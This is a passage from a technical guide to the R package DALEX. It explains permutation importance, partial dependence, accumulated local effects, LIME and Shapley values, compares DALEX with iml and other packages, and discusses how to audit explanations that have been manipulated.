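In the importance plot, each variable's bar runs from the model's original loss to its loss after shuffling that variable. For the linear model above, the bar for district runs from 282 to 1,019, and construction year has no visible bar. If the bars started at zero, the bar for construction year would reach 282, almost as far as the bar for number of rooms, which would reach 294.

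The left end of the bars matters most when the plot shows several models, because it shows how well each one predicts. The length of each bar shows how much the model relies on that variable. Plotting only the increases in loss would hide which models predict better. Biecek presented such comparisons as a unique feature of DALEX in 2018. These comparisons require the same loss function for every model, and preferably the same rows.

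In the book's comparison of three Titanic models, gender is the most important variable in all of them, followed by class. Fare is important only in the random forest. Fare and class are strongly correlated, and a random forest tends to spread importance over correlated variables, while other models may rely on just one of them. The difference is therefore not evidence that the forest found a pattern in fares that the other models missed. The `variable_groups` argument can be used to shuffle fare and class together, which gives a single importance score for passenger wealth.

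### Average profiles

`model_profile()` shows the direction and shape of a variable's effect. By default it draws a partial dependence profile, which averages the ceteris paribus profiles of many observations. Its height at *z* is $\bar f_j(z)$, the average prediction when variable *j* is set to *z* in every row.

For the apartments, this profile explains the puzzling residuals. The forest's curve for construction year is U-shaped, while the linear model can only fit a straight line. R-bloggers' *BASIC XAI with DALEX* describes the most expensive apartments as those built before the Second World War and after 1990. The missing yes-or-no variable is whether an apartment was built between those periods.

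The profile for surface shows the opposite weakness. Both models give a roughly straight line, but the forest's is flatter, because averaging over trees pulls its predictions towards the mean. The chapter *Partial-dependence Profiles* suggests using each model to repair the other. One way is to take the shape from the forest and put it in the regression:

```r
better <- lm(m2.price ~ . + I(construction.year < 1935 |
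                              construction.year > 1995),
             data = apartments)
```

SmarterPoland.pl reports a much lower RMSE for a linear model that combines the strengths of both. So the random forest was most useful here as a guide to building a simple model that replaced it, which is close to what Rudin would recommend. But the data are artificial, and their designers deliberately included the U-shape for users to find, so real data will rarely give such a clean result.

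Profiles use 100 randomly sampled rows by default. For an additive model, a different sample moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. In the apartments data, the linear model's predictions have a standard deviation of about 870, so the height of a profile from 100 rows has a standard error of almost 90. Small vertical gaps between two models' profiles may therefore come from the sampling. Calling `set.seed()` with the same number before computing each profile, or setting `N = NULL`, prevents this.

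### When opposite effects cancel

The average can hide effects that run in opposite directions. The chapter *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* gives an example with the function *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = (*x*₁ + 1)*x*₂ and eight observations in which *x*₂ equals *x*₁. The values are −1, −0.71, −0.43, −0.14, 0.14, 0.43, 0.71 and 1.

The ceteris paribus profile of *x*₁ for each observation is a straight line whose slope is that observation's *x*₂. Four lines fall and four rise. Their slopes add up to zero, so the partial dependence profile is flat, although changing *x*₁ affects all eight predictions. Averaging the profiles separately for negative and positive *x*₂ gives lines with slopes −0.57 and +0.57.

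With `groups = "gender"`, DALEX draws a separate average profile for each gender. The Titanic forest's predictions vary less with age for women than for men, so age and gender interact. If the user doesn't know which variable to split by, setting `k = 3` sorts the individual profiles into three clusters of similar shape and averages each one. Here, one cluster drops sharply before age 18, another declines steadily, and the third is almost flat. DALEX doesn't explain the clusters, so the user still has to find out who is in them.

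For the apartments, the profiles of all three clusters for construction year are U-shaped, and those for the ten districts are roughly parallel, which is good evidence against a strong interaction. But the default sample includes only about ten apartments per district, so grouped profiles usually need a larger `N`. The simplest check is to draw the individual curves behind the average with `plot(..., geom = "profiles")`.

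### Rows that could not exist

The main objection to permutation importance and partial dependence also applies to ceteris paribus profiles. When variables are correlated, changing one alone can create impossible rows, such as five rooms in 20 square metres. The model's predictions for these rows are unreliable, but DALEX gives them the same weight as any others.

The eight observations above show how serious this can be. Because *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal, three different models make exactly the same predictions on every row:

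| Model | Partial dependence on *x*₁ |
|---|---|
| (*x*₁ + 1)*x*₂ | flat |
| *x*₁² + *x*₁ | *z*² + *z* |
| *x*₂² + *x*₂ | flat |

No test on data of this kind could distinguish the models. Their profiles differ only because the models predict differently for combinations of values that never occur. The importance of *x*₁ also differs, because shuffling it leaves the last model's predictions unchanged but makes the other two much less accurate.

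Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*, tested permutation importance on simulated data where the right ranking was known. The outcome was a linear function of ten variables, and only the first two were correlated with each other. For random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above other variables with the same coefficient, and it overrated the pair more as their correlation increased. Linear regression did not have this problem because the true relationship was linear, so the fitted model remained accurate outside the data.

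They recommend methods that fit at least one more model, such as removing the variable and training again. This avoids impossible rows but doesn't measure how much the original model depends on the variable. If two variables carry the same information, a retrained model can do without either one, so both may appear unimportant even if the original model depends heavily on them. Retraining is suited to learning about the data. Auditing a model already in use means examining that model's behaviour, so permutation is still relevant as long as the auditor knows which rows are unrealistic.

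Another option is conditional importance, which shuffles a variable only among observations that are otherwise similar. *Permutation Feature Importance*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's book on interpretable machine learning, lists several ways to do this, including shuffling within subgroups, matching similar rows, and generating artificial copies of variables called knockoffs. According to the chapter, sampling realistic values can be harder than the original prediction task. Conditional importance also measures only what a variable adds to the others. `model_parts()` has no conditional option. The closest substitute is grouping correlated variables, which keeps the combinations within each group realistic.

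### Accumulated local effects

For profiles, DALEX does offer a partial solution. Accumulated local effects, which Apley and Zhu proposed, move each observation only a short distance from its real value. The method divides the variable's range into intervals. Within each interval, it takes the observations that actually lie there, moves them from the lower edge to the upper edge, and averages the changes in prediction. It then adds up these averages from left to right:

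$$\hat g_j^{\,ALE}(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(z)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}\in N_k}\left[f\left(x_i^{\,j=z_k}\right) - f\left(x_i^{\,j=z_{k-1}}\right)\right] - c,$$

where $N_k$ is the interval from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$, $n_k$ is the number of observations in it, $k(z)$ is the interval that contains *z*, and *c* is a constant that sets the height of the curve.

The function (*x*₁ + 1)*x*₂ again serves as an example, with four intervals of width 0.5. The first interval contains the observations with *x*₂ = −1 and −0.71, so the average change is −0.855 × 0.5 ≈ −0.43. The average changes in the other three are −0.14, +0.14 and +0.43. Adding these changes in order, starting from zero, gives a profile that falls to −0.57 in the middle and returns to zero, whereas the partial dependence profile was flat.

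In DALEX, `type = "accumulated"` draws the accumulated profile, weighting observations by their distance from each point instead of cutting the range into intervals. With `type = "conditional"`, DALEX averages predictions over observations near each value. This also avoids unrealistic observations, but it mixes the variable's effect with the effects of correlated variables. In the random forest for the apartment data, the conditional profile for surface is steeper than the others because larger apartments also have more rooms. The partial dependence and accumulated profiles run parallel, so the unrealistic apartments barely distorted the partial dependence profile. Drawing both profiles is an easy way to check for such distortion.

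An accumulated-effects curve joins changes measured on different observations, so the difference between its two ends doesn't describe how the prediction would change for any one of them. In the example, the curve ends where it began, but moving *x*₁ from −1 to 1 would raise the prediction by 2 for the observation with *x*₂ = 1 and lower it by 2 for the one with *x*₂ = −1. Narrow intervals contain few observations and give noisy estimates, while wide ones create unrealistic rows again. If two variables are perfectly correlated, even a small change to one alone creates a combination not found in the data. The three models in the table still get three different accumulated profiles.

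### Manipulated profiles

A partial dependence profile depends on the rows in the explainer as well as on the model, so someone who controls the rows can change the profile without changing the model. For the function (*x*₁ + 1)*x*₂, the profile for *x*₁ rises if the explainer contains only observations with positive *x*₂ and falls if it contains only those with negative *x*₂.

Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2022) developed this into an attack in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*. They searched for changes to the data that bend or shift the profile towards a chosen shape, using a genetic algorithm, which needs only the model's predictions, and a gradient method for neural networks. The attack can change the profile's shape only if the model has interactions, because in an additive model altering the other columns can only move the profile up or down.

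Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, attack the model instead. They change its predictions for combinations of values that hardly ever occur and leave most predictions for real people unchanged. Partial dependence also averages over the unrealistic combinations, so the altered model can discriminate while its profile looks harmless. Accumulated effects should be harder to manipulate this way because they stay close to real observations.

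Neither attack is likely when developers examine their own model. The risk arises when a company presents profiles to a regulator or customer as evidence of fairness. An auditor can prevent the data attack by building the explainer with independently collected rows. The auditor also needs to compare the model's predictions for real people across the groups in question, in case the model itself was altered.

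## How DALEX compares with LIME, SHAP and iml, and how widely it is used

Other packages offer most of the calculations described so far. LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining predictions, each with a Python library of the same name, while DALEX and iml are toolkits that put several methods behind one interface. DALEX and SHAP overlap, since `predict_parts(type = "shap")` in DALEX estimates Shapley values. The programs differ in how fast and how exactly they compute such values, what else they offer, and how they plot the results.

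### LIME's local model

LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") assumes that even a complicated model behaves simply close to a single observation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed it in 2016. The R package `lime` is a port of the Python library, according to CRAN's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*. The method has four steps:

1. Create artificial variants of the observation by drawing new values for its variables.
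2. Get the black box's prediction for each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the observation.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted predictions, usually a linear regression with a few variables, and report its coefficients.

Write *zᵢ* for the variants and *wᵢ* for their weights. The simple model *g* minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\left(f(z_i) - g(z_i)\right)^2,$$

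usually with a penalty that keeps the number of variables small. This makes LIME an imitation of the kind Rudin objects to, and its explanation is only as good as the fit.

iml has a variant that skips the sampling and weights existing rows instead. Dandl, Biecek and colleagues, in *Model Interpretation*, a chapter of a book on the R framework mlr3, apply it to a boosted model of credit risk. The model gives an applicant they call Charlie a 0.601 chance of being a good risk. The local regression, restricted to two variables, predicts 0.645. It reports an effect of −0.101 for having no checking account and −0.031 for a 12-month loan. Over Charlie's ten nearest neighbours, the regression misses the black box's prediction by 0.112 on average. Dandl and colleagues consider this good agreement, but the error is larger than either effect.

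The length of the loan raises Charlie's chance according to the Shapley values but lowers it in the regression, because the two methods use different baselines. iml multiplies the regression coefficient by the value, so −0.031 compares a 12-month loan with a loan of zero months. The Shapley value compares it with the average loan in the data, which lasts about 21 months. Both results imply that the model treats longer loans as riskier.

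A LIME explanation also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For example, for the function *f*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x* and the observation *x* = 0, the best straight line has a slope of −0.4 if equally weighted variants are spread evenly from −1 to 1, but +1.4 if they are spread from −2 to 2. The two lines give *x* opposite effects, but they explain 70% and 64% of the variation in the predictions, so the quality of the fit hardly helps to choose between them.

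Both R implementations use Gower distance by default and let users raise it to a power before converting it to a weight. `lime` gained this setting, `gower_pow`, in 2019, according to R-universe's *NEWS* for the package. With the default power of 1, a row at distance 0.1 gets a weight of 0.9 and a row at distance 0.5 still gets 0.5, so the explanation is not very local. A power of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.21 and 0.07, so the nearer row counts three times as much as the farther one. Running LIME with several powers shows whether the signs of the estimated effects stay the same.

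DALEX users can use LIME through `predict_surrogate()`, which Maksymiuk and Biecek added to DALEXtra in September 2020, according to R-universe's *NEWS* for DALEXtra. Its `type` argument selects the implementation from `lime`, iml or `localModel`, a package from Biecek's group. `lime` has its own `explain()`, so the prefix `DALEX::` matters here too. Unlike DALEX, `lime` can also explain models of text and images.

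### Shapley values for tree models

An exact Shapley value requires an average prediction for every set of variables, and 50 variables form about 10¹⁵ sets. The SHAP library includes TreeSHAP, a much faster algorithm for tree models. A tree's prediction depends only on the splits between its root and one leaf, so TreeSHAP can go down each tree once, tracking how many sets lead to each leaf. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, but not exponentially with the number of variables. *Fast TreeSHAP* proposes further speedups, because TreeSHAP can still take up most of the computing time on datasets with millions of rows.

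Biecek's group offers the TreeSHAP algorithm in R as `treeshap`. The package manual, ModelOriented's *Compute SHAP Values for Your Tree-Based Models Using the 'TreeSHAP' Algorithm*, lists support for `gbm`, `randomForest`, `ranger`, `xgboost` and `lightgbm`. With its default settings, DALEX needs nearly 390,000 predictions to explain one Titanic passenger. `treeshap` is the obvious choice for explaining all 2,207 people on board, which would take DALEX about 850 million predictions.

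TreeSHAP's values need not match those from DALEX, even with unlimited computing time. For boosted classifiers, TreeSHAP's values usually add up to log-odds, while DALEX explains probabilities by default. The programs also differ in how they treat variables not yet fixed at the values of the observation being explained. DALEX keeps each row's own values for these variables, while the original TreeSHAP follows both branches of a split on such a variable and weights each by the share of rows that went that way. If variables are correlated, the results can differ even if neither program has a bug.

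For other models, DALEX relies on the package `kernelshap` for its kernel estimates. The package calculates these exactly for up to eight variables and combines exact calculation with sampling for more (RDocumentation). In July 2025, its developers fixed an error in the kernel weights. They say the error typically made very little difference to the results and did not affect models whose interactions involve at most two variables (R-universe). They now test the results against Python's `shap`.

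Jullum, Lingjærde and colleagues, in *shapr*, take a different approach to correlated variables. Their package estimates which values the remaining variables are likely to have, given the ones already fixed, and averages over those:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{E}\left[f(x)\mid x_S = x_S^*\right].$$

They warn that ordinary kernel SHAP "may give a completely wrong answer" when variables depend strongly on one another. This is true if the goal is to estimate *v*(*S*) as defined here. But if a model uses only *x*₁, and *x*₂ is an exact copy of *x*₁, the conditional version splits the attribution equally between them, even though the model doesn't use *x*₂. DALEX attributes everything to *x*₁, which is the better answer for an auditor who wants to know which variables the model uses.

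### DALEX and iml

iml is the closest rival to DALEX. Like DALEX, it starts by wrapping the model together with data and a prediction function. For the apartment forest from the previous section:

```r
library("iml")

pred <- Predictor$new(flats_rf, data = apartments_test[, -1],
                      y = apartments_test$m2.price)
imp <- FeatureImp$new(pred, loss = "rmse",
                      compare = "difference", n.repetitions = 10)
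imp$plot()
```

iml uses R6 classes, whose objects carry their own functions, hence `imp$plot()`. DALEX uses the older S3 system, in which results are ordinary lists and tables that general functions such as `plot()` can handle. This is mostly a matter of taste, but the defaults matter more. iml shuffles each column five times and reports the *ratio* of the loss after shuffling to the original loss, whereas DALEX shuffles ten times and reports the loss itself. On iml's scale, district would score about 3.6 in the linear apartment model and construction year 1.0. The `compare` argument above makes iml report differences, and `type = "ratio"` makes DALEX report ratios.

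DALEX and iml both compute permutation importance, partial dependence, accumulated local effects, ceteris paribus profiles and Shapley values. DALEX adds break-down, residual diagnostics and a summary of model performance. iml adds a small decision tree that imitates the whole model, and Friedman's H-statistic, which measures how much of the variation in a joint effect comes from interaction, from 0 for none to 1 for all (Casalicchio, Molnar and Schratz, 2025). iml can also spread its calculations over several processor cores.

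The separate package `counterfactuals` works with iml's wrapper and looks for small changes that would alter a prediction. Its simplest method finds the most similar real row with the desired prediction. For a chance of at least 0.75, it returns an applicant 12 years younger than Charlie, with a loan 75 marks larger and a well-funded checking account. Customers can't become younger, so the package's more elaborate method lets users exclude variables such as age from the search.

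DALEX is stronger than iml at comparing models because it can plot any number of explanations on one chart, while iml plots one model at a time. Michael Mayer's `flashlight` also overlays models, and it may suit users who have survey weights because it applies them throughout its calculations. If a model's own structure already yields an importance measure, DALEX may be unnecessary. In the chapter *Explaining Models and Predictions* of *Tidy Modeling with R*, Max Kuhn and Julia Silge often choose the `vip` package for such measures, because these measures tend to be faster, and DALEX for methods that work on any model.

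### A survey with timings from 2021

Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared 27 R packages and disclosed that they had written some of them. They started from a public list of interpretability tools, kept those with at least 5,000 CRAN downloads, and searched the descriptions of 15,993 packages for more.

In their comparison, only DALEX with DALEXtra covers all six kinds of explanation, while iml covers four. But the categories, such as "model parts" and "predict profile", match the names of DALEX's own functions. A category for the strength of interactions across a dataset would have favoured iml.

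They also timed three toolkits on a laptop, using a random forest and the 2,207 Titanic records:

| Seconds | DALEX | flashlight | iml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 4.59 | 5.64 | 8.86 |
| Shapley values | 10.23 | 7.11 | 0.33 |
| Ceteris paribus profile | 0.05 | 0.03 | 10.02 |
| Partial dependence | 2.99 | 3.18 | 11.28 |

Most of the large gaps in speed arise because the packages do different amounts of computation. For Shapley values, both DALEX and iml drew 50 orderings of the variables. At each step DALEX averaged over 50 rows, while iml used a single row, so DALEX made about 20,000 predictions and iml several hundred. iml is faster as a result, but its estimates are noisier. In the linear apartment model, iml's default of 100 samples would give the attribution for surface a standard error of about 39 in price per square metre. DALEX would have no sampling error there if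 it averaged over all rows, because the order of the variables doesn't matter in an additive model.

For the ceteris paribus profile, iml computed a curve for every passenger, while DALEX computed a curve for only one. iml has no argument for selecting an observation, so the user has to build a wrapper that contains just that row. For partial dependence, DALEX used 1,000 rows and iml used all 2,207. This difference accounts for a little over half of the nearly fourfold gap on a logarithmic scale.

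The importance test wasn't equal either. DALEX measured 1 − AUC while iml measured log loss, and the call to DALEX used the default number of rows, which is now 1,000. But DALEX had an extra column to shuffle, because its explainer still included `survived` among the predictors, the same mistake as in the Titanic tutorial.

Maksymiuk and colleagues themselves warn against treating the timings as a final ranking, and both packages have had several releases since. Anyone choosing by speed should time the packages on their own model, with the same rows, loss and number of repetitions. For most purposes, what a package can do matters more:

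| Need | Tool |
|---|---|
| Several models on one chart | DALEX |
| One prediction, with interactions shown | DALEX |
| Shapley values for many rows of a tree model | `treeshap`, or `shap` in Python |
| Shapley values that account for correlated variables | `shapr` |
| Strength of interactions across a dataset | iml |
| Small changes that would alter a decision | `counterfactuals` with iml |
| Survey weights | `flashlight` |
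| Text or images | `lime` |

### Packages built on DALEX

Several other packages also take DALEX's explainer as input. `modelStudio` calculates a set of explanations in advance and saves them as an interactive web page, which a colleague can open without R. Producing the page took 183 seconds in the 2021 timings. `modelDown` produces a static website about a model, and `arenar` opens a live dashboard, Arena, that can compare several models. `survex` extends the methods to survival models, which predict the time until an event.

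`fairmodels` checks whether a model treats groups differently. For each group, it computes measures such as the share of favourable predictions and divides them by the reference group's values. By default it flags ratios below 0.8 or above 1.25. If a model approves 60% of men and 42% of women, and men are the reference group, the ratio is 0.7 and is flagged.

Biecek and four co-authors also wrote a Python version, `dalex`, from scratch. It provides the R package's main functions as methods of an `Explainer` class and includes the fairness check and the Arena dashboard. It can call `shap` and `lime`, so Python users can run `shap`'s faster tree algorithm through the `dalex` interface.

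### How many people use it

By March 2021, DALEX had fewer total downloads from CRAN than iml or lime. The October 2026 figures in this table come from R Observatory, a site that tracks R packages, and include its records for DALEX, iml (under the title *Interpretable Machine Learning*) and lime.

| | DALEX | iml | lime |
|---|---|---|---|
| All downloads to March 2021 | 99,688 | 126,471 | 110,090 |
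| Downloads in the past year | 108,900 | 82,200 | 163,200 |
| Downloads in the past 90 days | 19,500 | 14,300 | 8,100 |
| Downloads in the past 30 days | 6,300 | 5,500 | 3,000 |
| GitHub stars | 1,489 | 503 | 495 |
| CRAN packages that require it | 18 | 2 | 2 |

`lime` has the most downloads over the year but the fewest over the past 90 days. It averaged about 560 downloads a day in the first nine months and 90 a day after that. Automated downloads probably account for much of the earlier figure, since thousands of people are unlikely to have abandoned the package so suddenly. DALEX's monthly count also varies. In early June 2026, it had 9,360 downloads for the preceding month, about 50% more than in October.

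Download counts also include packages installed only because another package needs them. Installing DALEXtra also installs DALEX, and R Observatory counts 66,300 downloads of DALEXtra in a year, so it could account for more than half of DALEX's total. Installing DALEX likewise adds to the count for `kernelshap`, which it requires. Users who update a package several times are counted more than once, and those who download it from another mirror may not be counted.

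In March 2021, DALEX had 796 GitHub stars, while the main Python libraries, `lime` and `shap`, had 8,552 and 12,083. Stars are bookmarks, so they don't directly measure use. DALEX's total also includes stars from people interested only in its Python version, because the R and Python versions share a repository.

The number of packages that build on DALEX is a better sign of active use, but most of them come from the group that develops it. In July 2026, one CRAN package, DALEXtra, depended on Biecek's DALEX and 17 others imported it. DALEXtra and 13 of those 17 are the group's own. The other four, `ASML`, `h3sdm`, `tidysdm` and `viralx`, include tools for mapping where species live and for HIV research, so some people in applied science do build on DALEX.

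Citations wouldn't establish how widely DALEX is used either, because researchers can cite Biecek's 2018 article as background without running the package, and many who run software never cite it. Neither measure shows which functions people use, or whether an explanation led anyone to change a model.

Textbooks at least show what new users learn to do with DALEX. The mlr3 chapter covers `model_performance()`, `model_parts()`, `model_profile()`, `predict_parts()` and `predict_profile()`, but Biecek co-wrote it. Tidy Modeling with R is more independent evidence. In it, Kuhn and Silge use `explain_tidymodels()`, `predict_parts()`, `model_parts()` and `model_profile()` to explain house prices in Ames, Iowa. They also show that break-down attributions depend on the order of the variables. For one duplex, the construction year lowers the random forest's predicted price by 16% in the default order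 and by 21% in the order chosen for a linear model.

In their books, Kuhn and Silge calculate permutation importance on the training data, while Dandl and colleagues recommend test data for any explanation that measures error. Training rows make the error look too small, and readers who copy the Ames code can avoid this by passing held-out rows as `data` and their prices as `y`.
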